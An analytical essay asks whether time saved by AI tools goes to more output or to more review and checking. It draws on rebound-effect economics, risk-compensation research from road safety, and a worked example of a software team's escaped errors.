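# Do AI productivity gains go to more output or to more oversight?

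## What counts as a productivity gain, and where it can go

A productivity gain is a fall in the time or money that a given amount of work takes. AI tools now bring such gains to programming, office work, medicine and research. An organization can use the time it saves to produce more, to check its work more carefully, or for neither. Its choice matters to people outside the organization because many of its mistakes affect them, as when a customer receives faulty software or somebody misreads a patient's scan.

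The worry that productivity gains will go to output rather than oversight is older than AI. Economists study the rebound effect, in which cheaper production leads to more production, which offsets part of the expected saving. Safety researchers study a similar effect, risk compensation, in which people take more risks when they are better protected. If an organization gets a tool that could make its work safer, either effect could lead it to do more work instead, at the same level of risk or a higher one.

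A software team might finish 40 changes a week. Each change takes one programmer 2 hours to write and a colleague half an hour to review, so the team works 100 hours. If an AI coding assistant halves the writing time, the same 40 changes take 60 hours, which frees 40 hours a week.

### Terms

Throughput is the amount of finished work an organization produces in a given time, which here is 40 changes a week. The software industry often uses the word more broadly. DORA, a Google research program on software delivery, counts three things as throughput: how often a team deploys changes, how long a change takes to reach users, and how fast the team recovers from a failed deployment. A plain count of changes is cruder, and a team can inflate it by splitting one change into two, but it measures volume separately from speed.

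Oversight is work by people or automated checks to find and stop errors or harms, before or after release. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI research more strictly, as the extent to which people understand the process and exercise informed control over it. By this definition, a reviewer who spends time on a change but approves it without understanding it has exercised very little oversight, so review hours are only a rough measure.

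Oversight per unit is oversight effort divided by output. The team starts with 20 hours of oversight a week, or half an hour per change. Total oversight and oversight per change can move in opposite directions.

Review coverage is the share of output that gets any review, however shallow. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined pull requests (proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they are accepted) at open-source AI projects. Where they detected no AI use, human review coverage stayed at about 80 percent between early 2024 and mid-2026, while reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by more than half. Depth seems to matter at least as much as coverage. McIntosh (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, estimated for three large open-source projects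 that low coverage was associated with up to two additional defects per component after release, and low reviewer participation with up to five.

An escaped error is one that passes every check and reaches users or patients. Nobody can count these errors directly, because someone has to notice them first. The closest measure in common industry use is what DORA calls instability, which consists of two ratios: the share of deployments that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned responses to an incident.

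### The accounting identity

The hours that a tool saves have to go somewhere:

*hours saved = hours spent on extra output + hours spent on extra oversight + hours taken as slack or lost to overhead*

Slack is time that goes to neither production nor checking, such as longer breaks or a shorter day. Overhead is time spent learning the tool, instructing it, and redoing what it got wrong. Hours that the organization eliminates by cutting staff count as slack here.

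The identity is true by definition and predicts nothing, but a claim about one term constrains the rest. If a manager reports 40 hours saved and 40 extra hours of programming, that implies no additional time went to review.

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations in late 2024. Of those who used AI chatbots, 85 percent said they moved saved time to other tasks, about 30 percent spent more time on the task that had become faster, and fewer than 10 percent took more breaks or leisure (the answers overlap). This suggests that slack is small, but the "other tasks" could be production or checking.

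By contrast, Suh and Oh (2026) conclude in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* that Korean workers took the gain mainly as leisure on the job. They surveyed 5,512 workers in 2025. Those who had used generative AI in the previous week reported an average fall of 3.8 percent in working time, and the correlation between time saved and change in output was almost zero (0.008). Suh and Oh inferred the leisure partly from flat output, though, and output would also stay flat if workers spent the saved time on checking. Both surveys rely on workers' own estimates.

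Overhead is the hardest term to keep distinct from the others. Semafor's *Time well spent?* (2026) reported on a survey by the software company Workday in which nearly 40 percent of the time that AI saved went to rework, which included rewriting, fact-checking and correcting errors. That category combines overhead, such as rewriting a bad draft, with fact-checking, which is oversight because it stops errors before release. But if the tool introduced those errors, the extra checking may only bring the work back to its earlier quality, so oversight hours can rise without making anything safer.

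### The 40-change example

In the example of the team with 40 hours to spend, suppose that 10 percent of changes are faulty, with or without AI, and that a reviewer catches 40 percent of faults in 15 minutes, 60 percent in 30 minutes and 90 percent in 90 minutes. These catch rates are invented, but they fall within the range of 31 to 93 percent that *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001) gives for peer reviews, with a median of around 60 percent.

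Escaped errors then follow from one multiplication:

*escaped errors = changes × share faulty × (1 − share caught)*

The table compares the original week with three ways of spending the gain. The team works 100 hours in every row.

| Use of the gain | Changes per week | Review hours per change | Total review hours | Faulty changes | Share caught | Escaped errors per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
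| Before AI | 40 | 0.5 | 20 | 4 | 60% | 1.6 |
| More review | 40 | 1.5 | 60 | 4 | 90% | 0.4 |
| Same care, more changes | about 67 | 0.5 | 33 | 6.7 | 60% | 2.7 |
| Twice the changes | 80 | 0.25 | 20 | 8 | 40% | 4.8 |

A team that puts all 40 hours into review cuts its escaped errors by three quarters. If it instead doubles its output, its escaped errors triple, because it still spends only 20 hours on review, as it did before AI, and has twice as many changes to cover.

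The team that keeps its standard of care puts about 27 of its saved hours into writing and 13 into review, which raises its total oversight by two thirds. Reviewers still spend half an hour on each change and catch the same share of faults, so each change is as likely as before to carry an error to users. But the team now makes more changes, so 2.7 errors escape each week instead of 1.6. If every escaped error forced a repair, DORA's ratios would stay the same.

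To hold escaped errors at 1.6 with 67 changes a week, reviewers would have to catch 76 percent of faults, or the share of faulty changes would have to drop from 10 percent to 6. With 80 changes and 15 minutes to review each, the faulty share would have to drop to about 3.3 percent. That could happen. Chan and colleagues say that AI systems might make fewer errors than people, or more. A skeptic should probably first challenge the assumption that the faulty share stays at 10 percent.

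Whether the total number of errors is the right measure depends on the harm they cause. A customer who gets two thirds more features and two thirds more bugs may see the trade-off as unchanged. The total matters more when the errors hurt people who don't benefit from the output, or when a single error can do irreversible damage.

### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that AI gains come at the expense of oversight may mean that each unit of output gets less oversight, that more errors get past review in total, or that the organization knowingly accepts more risk. Any of these can be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

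The team with constant care shows that errors can rise while oversight per unit stays level. Oversight per unit can also fall without an increase in errors, if the work has fewer faults to begin with. Whether errors appear to rise can also depend on how they are measured. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company that set out to double its output with AI, and where human review became thinner. The share of changes that were reverts, meaning changes that undo an earlier one, fell slightly, but the number of reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4 because developers were producing more changes. Neither measure includes errors that nobody noticed or bothered to undo.

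An error count cannot establish whether a team knowingly accepted a risk, because that depends on what the team decided. The team with 80 changes a week may never have chosen to spend 15 minutes on each review. Perhaps the queue grew and each reviewer sped up a little. The consultancy BCG (2026) found that 66 percent of frontline workers who regularly use AI get limited or no guidance on what to do with the time it saves. This fits gradual drift better than deliberate choice, at least in ordinary offices, although BCG asked about time and not about risk. The distinction affects the remedy, because a manager who has never seen the error count may act differently after seeing it, while one who has already accepted the risk needs a different incentive.

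### Human and automated oversight

So far every review hour has been a person's. Software can now review software, and this makes "more oversight" an ambiguous phrase.

The AI company Anthropic reported in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) that code output per engineer had grown by 200 percent in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. It introduced a tool that uses a group of AI agents to look for bugs in each pull request. The share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16 percent to 54 percent. People still decide whether to approve a change.

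Automated oversight clearly went up. We can't tell from these figures whether human oversight did, because the company, which sells the tool, didn't report how long its engineers spend reading each change. An engineer with a list of likely bugs might read more closely, or might glance at the list, see nothing alarming and approve the change.

Automated review also falls outside the accounting identity, because it uses money and computing power rather than staff hours. Anthropic puts the average price of a review at $15 to $25. The team with 80 changes a week could therefore put all its saved hours into new code and still buy an automated review of every change for $1,200 to $2,000 a week. Suppose the tool catches half of the errors that human reviewers miss. Escaped errors then fall from 4.8 to 2.4, which is still more than the 1.6 before AI. If the reviewers come to rely on the tool and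 their own catch rate drops from 40 to 20 percent, the number rises to 3.2.

Using both kinds of review helps more if they find different things. Boehm and Basili observed long ago that peer reviews, analysis tools and testing catch different classes of defects, which gives some reason for optimism. It is less clear whether this holds when an AI reviewer checks AI-written code, since the reviewer may miss the same defects as the AI that wrote it.

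Many developers already combine human and AI review. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), between 39 and 46 percent of respondents, depending on the use, had AI draft review comments with a person in the loop, and between 13 and 23 percent let it comment autonomously. A figure for review coverage that combines these kinds of review is almost meaningless. The survey also did not support the idea that using AI for review removes the difficulty of reviewing so much AI-assisted code.

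### The case for expecting more oversight

There is a reasonable argument that faster work should lead to better checking. Chan and colleagues point out that once AI handles routine coding and experiments, researchers could spend more of their time on oversight. AI systems leave extensive logs, so their work may be easier to audit than a person's. Continuous monitoring, which few employees would tolerate, is feasible for AI agents. AI could also speed up the development of tools that oversee work better or more cheaply than people can.

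Humlum and Vestergaard found that 35 percent of the new AI-related work in their Danish survey consisted of quality review or of ethics and compliance tasks. But only about 8 to 17 percent of chatbot users had taken on any new tasks, depending on whether their employer promoted the tools. Some of the checking also dealt with problems that AI had created, such as teachers having to detect AI-written homework. Still, the survey suggests that not every spare hour goes into output.

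The argument shows that an organization can check more, but not that it will. Chan and colleagues distinguish oversight capacity from the oversight an organization achieves, and note that it may leave capacity unused because of cost or negligence. They add that researchers might use the time they gain to make AI more capable, which would increase the oversight needed. In the 40-change example, the organization has a reason to favor output, because an hour of writing now yields a whole change instead of half of one, while an hour of review covers no more than it did before.

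## The rebound effect: why cheaper work leads to more work

In the 1860s many people in Britain hoped that better engines and furnaces would make the country's coal last longer. The economist William Stanley Jevons replied in *The Coal Question* (1865) that this was "wholly a confusion of ideas", because using coal more efficiently would lead Britain to burn more of it.

Jevons reasoned that the coal an industry burns equals the number of plants times the average amount each one burns. If a blast furnace needs less coal per ton of iron, profits rise, investors build more furnaces, the price of iron falls and customers buy more of it. Jevons expected the additional furnaces to burn more coal than the existing ones saved. His main evidence was the steam engine, which by his count became at least ten times as efficient in under a century while steam power spread through mines, mills and shipping.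 An early engine by Thomas Savery had wasted so much heat that it never came into general use and so, Jevons wrote, consumed no coal.

Jevons made an exception for household fires, where he thought most of the coal saved would stay saved. He also compared coal to labor, where he considered the principle already familiar. The sewing machine, for instance, saved seamstresses' labor, and they often ended up earning more than before. Economists who apply his paradox to AI and office work are therefore applying it to labor, as he did.

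The argument returned around 1980, when Daniel Khazzoom pointed to evidence that households' demand for heating, hot water and cooking responded strongly enough to price that more efficient appliances could increase energy use. Leonard Brookes independently reached similar conclusions. Saunders (1992), in *The Khazzoom-Brookes Postulate and Neoclassical Growth*, gave both their names to the general claim that, at constant energy prices, cost-effective efficiency gains raise an economy's energy use above what it would otherwise have been. Saunders found that standard growth theory allows this under fairly reasonable conditions, but did not claim to have proved it. According to *The Energy Rebound Battle* in Issues in Science and Technology, whether efficiency gains raised energy use in these models depended on how easily energy can replace labor, capital and materials.

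Sorrell (2007) led a review of more than 500 studies and reports for the UK Energy Research Centre, *The Rebound Effect*, and judged the postulate unverified. He thought it more plausible for general-purpose technologies that producers adopt at an early stage, such as steam engines, than for technologies like home insulation. AI tools look more like steam engines in these respects, so backfire should not be ruled out for them.

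### Calculating the rebound

Economists measure the effect as the share of an expected saving that fails to appear:

*rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)*

The expected saving is what an organization would save if it kept producing the same amount. A rebound of zero means it gets the full saving, 100 percent means it saves nothing, and anything higher, called backfire, means it uses more than before.

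Direct rebound is extra use of the thing that became cheaper, as when the owner of an efficient car drives more. Indirect rebound comes from spending the savings elsewhere, perhaps on a flight. Economy-wide rebound is the total, including the effects of changed prices and faster growth. If a team adopts an AI coding tool, direct rebound would be more programming by that team, and indirect rebound might be a new sales department that the company pays for with the savings.

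For small improvements, direct rebound equals the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity demanded rises when the price falls by 1 percent. If hours per unit fall by 1 percent and demand rises by half a percent, total hours fall by only half a percent, so the rebound is 50 percent.

For large ones, the two diverge. In the example of the team with 40 changes a week, AI cut the time per change from 2.5 hours to 1.5, an expected saving of 40 percent. Suppose that the cost to whoever orders the changes falls in proportion, and that the elasticity is the same at every price. Total hours are then multiplied by 0.6 to the power of (1 − elasticity).

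| Price elasticity | Changes per week | Total hours | Change in hours | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | −40% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 52 | 77 | −22.5% | 44% |
| 1 | 67 | 100 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 86 | 129 | +29% | 173% |

A salaried team of fixed size will probably work its 100 hours whatever the elasticity is, so its rebound in hours will be 100 percent unless people take some of the saved time as slack. The elasticity matters more over a year or two, when the company decides how many programmers to employ.

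### What energy researchers have measured

Driving is the best-studied case. Researchers usually look at how people respond to fuel prices, because efficiency varies too little in most data to compare how far people drive in more and less efficient cars. This assumes that drivers react the same way to cheaper fuel as to a more efficient car. In *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015) put direct rebound at 5 to 40 percent, and mostly at 5 to 25 percent, based on studies of driving, gasoline and household electricity that they considered reliable.

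Estimates of the rebound effect can depend heavily on which elasticity is used. Sorrell shows that the response of fuel purchases to fuel prices implies a long-run rebound of up to 64 percent for driving, whereas the response of distance driven implies about 30 percent. When fuel is expensive, people also buy more efficient cars, which reduces their fuel purchases without reducing how far they drive.

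For heating, Sorrell summarizes 15 studies that measured homes before and after an improvement. Energy savings generally fell short of engineers' predictions by 10 to 50 percent, but only part of this shortfall was rebound, and some came from poor predictions and faulty installation. Indoor temperatures typically rose by 0.4 to 0.8 °C, and about half of that was physical, since an insulated house cools more slowly even if nobody touches the thermostat. Sorrell concludes that direct rebound for heating should typically be below 30 percent, though most of the studies had no control group. Rebound was smaller in homes that were already warm.

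The same confusion could easily arise with AI. If a company expects to save 40 percent of its programming hours but saves 25 percent, the gap may come from extra output, or the tool may be worse than its vendor promised.

A new tool can also change what people want to do. Gillingham and colleagues describe a Mexican program that subsidized efficient appliances. Electricity use fell by only 7 percent when households replaced a refrigerator, and it rose when they replaced an air conditioner. The new appliances may have been larger or quieter, so people may have been responding to a better product as well as a cheaper one. I expect this problem to arise constantly with AI assistants, because they let people attempt work they would not have tried before.

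Economy-wide estimates are higher and much less certain. In what they called a subjective assessment, Gillingham and colleagues did not expect total rebound to exceed 60 percent in most cases. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 21 studies that simulate a whole economy with and without an efficiency gain. The average rebound was 58 percent and the median 55 percent, but results ranged from about 12 percent to more than 200 percent when researchers varied their assumptions. Another 12 studies that used other methods averaged 71 percent.

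Some of this spread reflects real differences between economies. One simulation found a rebound of more than 100 percent for Scotland, while a similar one for the whole UK found about 30 percent. Brockway and colleagues attribute most of the gap to Scotland's large electricity exports to England and Wales. A producer with a big outside market can sell the extra output that an efficiency gain makes possible.

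Much of the rest comes from assumptions, above all about the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers swap one input for another when their relative costs change. In Saunders's growth model, short-run rebound equals this elasticity divided by one minus energy's share of costs (Stern, 2020, *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?*). With a cost share of 10 percent, an elasticity of 0.7 gives a rebound of 78 percent, and an elasticity of 0.25 gives 28 percent. Economists have published estimates near both elasticities. Gillingham and colleagues note that this kind of model would show no rebound if producers had to use energy and other inputs in fixed proportions.

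Two studies that rely more on historical US data both put the rebound at around 100 percent. Stern, who co-wrote one of them, considers this approach promising but concedes that it is easy to question whether either study isolated an efficiency improvement. His study treats any drop in energy use not explained by prices or GDP as an efficiency gain. The other, by Rausch and Schwerin, uses a model in which cheaper machinery increases energy use whatever the inputs. Gillingham and colleagues object more generally that nobody can observe the same economy without its efficiency gains. The direct estimates deserve more confidence, but they mostly cover consumers in rich countries, and Jevons might have expected less rebound from consumers than from industry.

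### How strongly demand for AI-assisted work responds

Demand for software is plausibly more elastic than demand for driving. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) points out that low development costs now make it worthwhile to build software for one person or for a temporary need. Backfire would require total demand to grow more than proportionally as costs fall, and the paper leaves open whether it will.

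*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that cheaper output increases employment in an occupation if customers buy much more of that output and technology cannot easily take over the workers' remaining tasks. Its example uses elasticities of substitution of 0.5 and 5, which are illustrative values, not estimates.

The available market data cover demand for AI, not labor. *State of AI* (2026) analyzed 100 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) from customers of OpenRouter, a service that offers many models. Overall, demand responded little to price. The paper found some evidence of a Jevons effect among very cheap, fast models, with people using them for so many more tasks that total token use rose. But better models tend to cost more, so the weak relationship between price and use may partly reflect differences in quality.

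Cheaper AI may also lead firms to use more of it per task. In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), firms respond to lower token prices by adopting more complex AI agents, which need more tokens per task. This can raise total spending even as the price falls, but the paper's estimate of how strongly firms respond comes from a simulation.

None of this establishes how many hours of human work a fall in cost brings back. The Korean survey that found almost no correlation between time saved and output suggests, at face value, very little rebound so far. But it covers individual workers over a short period, and the rebound Jevons described takes time, because prices must first fall and new customers must appear.

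### From more output to less checking

The moderate energy estimates are less reassuring for oversight than for energy use. An efficient furnace uses less coal per ton of iron, so Britain still burns less coal if the rebound is below 100 percent. AI that speeds up programming reduces hours per change but does not by itself reduce errors per change, so any positive rebound lets more errors escape. With a price elasticity of 0.5 and the same care per change, escaped errors rise from 1.6 to about 2.1 a week, even though the team works fewer hours. A tool that reduced errors per change would be a closer parallel to the furnace.

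Gillingham and colleagues regard rebound as a benefit unless it severely harms outsiders, but they are discussing a product that stays the same while its quantity grows. If each change also gets less review, customers get a different product.

Rebound theory does not predict whether that will happen. If a regulator requires half an hour of human review for every change, review time grows in proportion to output. The requirement also limits the rebound, because a team with 100 hours a week could release at most 200 changes even if writing them took no time. Without such a rule, the team can spend less time reviewing each change.

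The elasticity of substitution between writing and review gives a rough estimate of how review time per change responds when writing gets faster. When writing time per change halves, review time per change is multiplied by 0.5 to the power of this elasticity. The table holds the team's total at 100 hours a week, so the last column is also the percentage of time spent on review.

| Elasticity of substitution | Review per change | Changes per week | Review hours per week |
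|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 30 min | 40 | 20 |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 30 min | 67 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 21 min | 74 | 26 |
| 1 | 15 min | 80 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 11 min | 85 | 15 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the team spends more hours and a larger share of its time on review than before AI, because AI sped up writing but not reviewing. Yet each change gets about 30 percent less review time. A manager who looked only at timesheets would conclude that the team had become more careful. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) derives the general rule that people who get better at a task spend a larger share of their time on it if the elasticity is above 1, and a smaller share if it is below 1. This is a theoretical result, and the elasticity for writing and reviewing code is unknown.

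The opposing force is the income effect. A team that can do its old work in 60 hours has 40 hours left over, and it may want to spend some of them on safety. The table assumes that this effect raises output and review in the same proportion, so review per change never exceeds 30 minutes. It would rise only if an organization wanted disproportionately more safety as it got richer, or ran out of changes worth making. In energy use, wealth does seem to change the mix. Stern describes a model by Hart, fitted to data from developed economies, where efficiency gains had reduced energy use per unit of GDP by less than expected. In the model, a rebound of 50 percent explains part of that gap, and richer consumers' choice of more energy-intensive goods explains the rest. Richer software companies might similarly choose more safety, though the energy result doesn't show that they do.

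The cost of mistakes should also discourage companies from shortening reviews. In *The Headless Firm* (2026), the cost of having an AI agent do a task is the cost of computing plus the expected cost of errors. The error term grows with the value at stake, so it can stay large even when computing is almost free. By similar reasoning, a company that pays for its own errors and can hire reviewers at a steady wage has no reason to shorten reviews merely because writing got cheaper. Another minute of review costs what it did before and prevents as much harm. The pressure to shorten reviews comes when reviewers are scarce, because each hour of their time then delays more output, or when somebody else pays for the errors.

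Average review time can also fall harmlessly if easier programming leads people to build many small, temporary tools, which may need less checking than a payment system does. A fall in review time per change is more worrying when it occurs among changes of similar risk.

Rebound could even favor oversight if checking gets cheaper. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) proposes a "Jevons hypothesis for machine evaluation": when automated checks become much cheaper and faster, organizations will run many that were not worth the cost before. This is a hypothesis, not a measurement, and it depends on organizations having wanted more checks in the first place. It may also fail if people don't trust the checker, or if dealing with its results costs more than running it. Suppose the team with 80 changes a week buys an automated review of each one, and a programmer needs ten minutes to go through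 each review's findings. That takes more than 13 hours a week, two thirds of the time the team has for human review.

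## Risk compensation: how protection changes the risk people accept

Unlike a rebound, which begins when work takes less time or money, risk compensation begins when mistakes get rarer or do less damage. It can therefore occur even if a tool saves nobody any time. James Hedlund, who reviewed the evidence in a 2000 lecture to injury-prevention specialists, described the idea that people "use up" added safety by taking more risks.

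Before it had an AI assistant, the team with 40 changes a week let 1.6 errors a week escape. Suppose it buys an automated checker that stops half of the errors its reviewers miss. If everybody works as before, 0.8 errors escape each week. But the team had accepted 1.6 before, and its reviewers could return to that level by reading less carefully and catching only 20 percent of errors instead of 60. Compensation, like rebound, is the share of the expected improvement that does not occur.

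If 1.2 errors escape, the team has offset half of the checker's benefit. At 1.6 it has offset all of it, and above that more errors escape than would without the checker.

### Peltzman and the car safety rules

The best-known evidence comes from cars. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required several safety features. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists five: a padded instrument panel, dual brakes, a windshield that is hard to penetrate, a steering column that absorbs energy in a crash, and a seat belt for everyone in the car. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman asked whether people would drive the same way once their cars had these features.

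Peltzman assumed that drivers trade safety against what he called driving intensity, meaning speed, thrills and whatever else they enjoy about driving less carefully. A padded dashboard makes any given speed less deadly, so a rational driver goes faster. The theory does not predict how much faster, as Vrolix (2006) explains in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, and the driver may well end up safer than before. But the dashboard does not protect pedestrians, who now face faster cars.

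To test this, Peltzman used US accident data from 1947 to 1972. He estimated how death rates before the rules had moved with alcohol use, youth, speed, income, the cost of accidents and a time trend, then used those relationships to project death rates for the years after the rules. Actual death rates were no lower than projected. He was most confident that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted as a chapter epigraph in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). He also found that deaths had shifted from drivers to pedestrians and that accidents with only property damage had increased. He made a milder claim about behavior in a monograph from the same year, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), where he called the evidence broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

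The projection is the weak point because nobody could observe the United States without the rules, so any error in the forecast would look like a change in how people drove. Robert Crandall and John Graham (1984) extended the data to 1981 and added variables such as car weight, truck traffic and the share of driving on rural roads. They still found signs of extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel out the lives saved inside cars. Robertson (1977), in *A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"*, went further and judged Peltzman's conclusions unwarranted.

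Perhaps the most awkward result for Peltzman comes from *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981), which used more detailed data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978. The federal standards were associated with substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile and somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists. If drivers had offset their new protection by driving more recklessly, those collisions should have become more common. The study estimated about 37,000 fewer deaths in total. A complete offset therefore looks unlikely for these rules, though a partial one remains possible.

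### Wilde's constant level of risk

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim, which he called risk homeostasis. In his theory, people have a target level of risk and adjust their behavior until the risk they perceive matches it, as a thermostat does with temperature. A safety measure therefore brings only a temporary improvement unless it changes the target. Wilde thought that rewards for driving without crashes and penalties for crashing could change the target, but that better brakes and wider roads could not.

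The standard example of risk compensation is a case where perceived danger increased. In 1967 Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right. Deaths and injuries per head immediately fell sharply, apparently because drivers thought the roads were more dangerous and took great care. Within a year, accident rates had returned to their previous level. This is good evidence that people respond to perceived danger and that the response fades with familiarity. It is weaker evidence that people aim for a fixed level of risk, because by then drivers had learned the new rules and the roads were presumably about as dangerous as before.

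Critics object that Wilde never explained how people set their target level of risk or how anyone could measure it. If accidents fall and stay low, a defender can always reply that the target must have fallen too. William Evans and John Graham (1991) rejected the theory after finding that US seat-belt laws cut deaths among car occupants by about 8 percent, in line with engineers' predictions. Vrolix nevertheless sees general agreement that road users adapt to some safety measures.

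An organization can have a target risk more literally than a driver can. Suppose a company tolerates ten incidents a quarter and lets its teams release faster whenever incidents are below that number. If a better checking tool reduces incidents, teams will release faster until incidents are back at ten, even if nobody feels safer.

### What happened when more people wore seat belts

Seat belts allow a test of risk compensation because they can protect only people inside the car. If belts change the number of pedestrians and cyclists who die, they must do so by changing how people drive.

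Early studies tended to favor Peltzman. Andrew Harvey and James Durbin estimated that after Britain made seat belts compulsory in 1983, casualties among car drivers fell by 23 percent, while deaths rose by 7.8 percent among pedestrians and 13.4 percent among cyclists, though they were cautious about the cause. Evans and Graham also found more deaths among cyclists and pedestrians in US states with weakly enforced laws, though they rejected Wilde's theory.

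Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), pointed out that people are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous. Belt use and deaths can therefore rise together even if belts make nobody careless, which is a problem for studies that compare the two directly.

Their solution relied on the timing of the laws. Nearly every US state adopted a belt law between 1983 and 1997, but in different years. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt raised belt use by about 22 percentage points. Laws that let police fine people only after stopping them for another offense raised it by about 11 points. Cohen and Einav used only the differences in belt use that they could attribute to the laws, which removes the effect of people buckling up because the roads are dangerous.

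Cohen and Einav found that higher seat belt use reduced deaths among occupants and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among people outside the car. They could reproduce some of the earlier evidence for compensation, but it disappeared once they accounted for drivers' reasons for wearing belts.

They did find that belts saved fewer lives than the government expected. They estimated that raising national use from 68 to 90 percent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, compared with an official figure of 5,536. Their results for pedestrians and cyclists give little support to the idea that careless driving explains the gap, although a small effect would have been hard to detect because only about 5,000 people outside cars died each year, compared with 35,000 occupants. The gap may instead arise because the last people to start wearing belts differ from those who start early.

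Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, replicated the analysis and extended it to 2019. Laws with strong enforcement reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9 percent, and most estimates again showed no effect on people outside the car. But when they gave populous states more weight, moves from weak to strong enforcement coincided with more deaths among people outside the car in three of four versions of the analysis. Overall, compensation for seat belts looks small and may be zero.

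Controlled experiments have still found that people compensate. Frederick Streff and Scott Geller had volunteers drive go-karts, and those who put on a belt after first driving without one sped up. Wiel Janssen found that habitual non-wearers drove faster on a Dutch freeway when he made them wear belts, and a follow-up found new wearers still driving faster and following more closely. These findings are compatible with the results for whole states, because someone can drive a little faster without causing enough additional deaths to show up in national statistics.

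### Antilock brakes, stock cars and face masks

The strongest road evidence for risk compensation involves antilock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking so that a driver can steer while braking hard. In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cabs with or without these brakes. Without random assignment, cautious drivers might have chosen the cabs with better brakes. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and observed behavior in 1985 and 1986.

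The cabs with antilock brakes had slightly more accidents, though the difference was not statistically significant. Their drivers went faster, took corners more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and more often forced another road user to act quickly to avoid a collision. Another year of records again showed no overall difference, but the cabs with antilock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where such brakes should help. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safe and overestimating what the brakes could do.

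The trial's results are consistent with compensation of around 100 percent, or somewhat more or less, because one taxi company has too few accidents for a precise estimate. Taxi drivers in Oslo behaved similarly in a study by Fridulv Sagberg and colleagues, following the car ahead by 2.2 seconds with antilock brakes and 2.8 seconds without them.

Crash statistics for ordinary drivers are harder to interpret. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, reported that an apparent increase in single-car crashes almost completely offset the advantage of antilock brakes. Faster driving could explain this, but Charles Farmer and colleagues found that crashes involving cars with these brakes killed fewer people outside the car and more of its occupants, the reverse of the shift Peltzman described. Drivers who can steer during an emergency stop may be avoiding the pedestrian and leaving the road, a side effect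 of the technology that would occur even if nobody drove less carefully.

In *Notes on risk compensation*, Philip Trammell considers the evidence for a large risk compensation effect especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock car racing series, citing Sobel and Nesbit (2007) and Pope and Tollison (2010). Going slightly faster noticeably improves a racing driver's chance of winning, but it gets a commuter home only a minute earlier. Compensation in racing is therefore a poor guide to ordinary traffic, although it may be a better guide to companies that compete to release a product first.

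Protection can also lead to more caution. COSSA (2023), an American association of social science organizations, described a study from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. People who voluntarily wore masks outdoors stayed farther from others than people without masks did. If masks had made people careless, those wearing them might have stood closer. However, the comparison cannot establish that masks caused the distance, because cautious people may both wear masks and keep their distance.

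The same article describes an experiment with delivery drivers at two stores. Drivers at one store helped set a goal of stopping completely at intersections at least 80 percent of the time, while managers at the other imposed the same goal. Both groups met it, but only the drivers who had helped choose it also began to use their turn signals and seat belts more. Programmers might likewise become more careful elsewhere if they pick a checking tool because they worry about errors, but might not if their manager installs it. Two stores are weak evidence for this, but the idea would be easy to test.

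### When an organization should be expected to compensate

Hedlund proposed four conditions for risk compensation. People must notice the protection, it must affect them, they must have a motive to take more risk, and they must be free to change their behavior. If one of these is missing, he expected little or no compensation.

The Munich trial fits these conditions well. Drivers can feel antilock brakes working, the brakes make hard braking easier, a faster taxi can take more fares, and nobody supervises each corner. Airbags are harder for drivers to notice, since most people never see one inflate. Several researchers have found weaker compensation for devices that limit injuries than for devices that prevent crashes, but the evidence on airbags is mixed. Steven Peterson and colleagues compared insurance claims across four pairs of years and found that cars with new airbags had relatively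 more injury claims in two pairs and no change in the other two.

The conditions need care when applied to organizations. A driver both feels the brakes and chooses the speed, but a company divides these roles among different people. Programmers will easily notice an AI tool that comments on every code change and may review less carefully as a result, even if the manager who sets release dates has barely heard of it. Or a manager may see incidents fall and bring the next release forward, while the reviewers feel no safer than before. Researchers who observed only the reviewers would then wrongly conclude that nobody had compensated.

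Programmers and their employers also have different motives. A programmer on a fixed salary gains little from additional releases but might like to spend less time reading other people's code, while the company may have customers waiting for new releases. So the same tool could lead to shorter reviews in one firm and more releases in another, depending on who decides.

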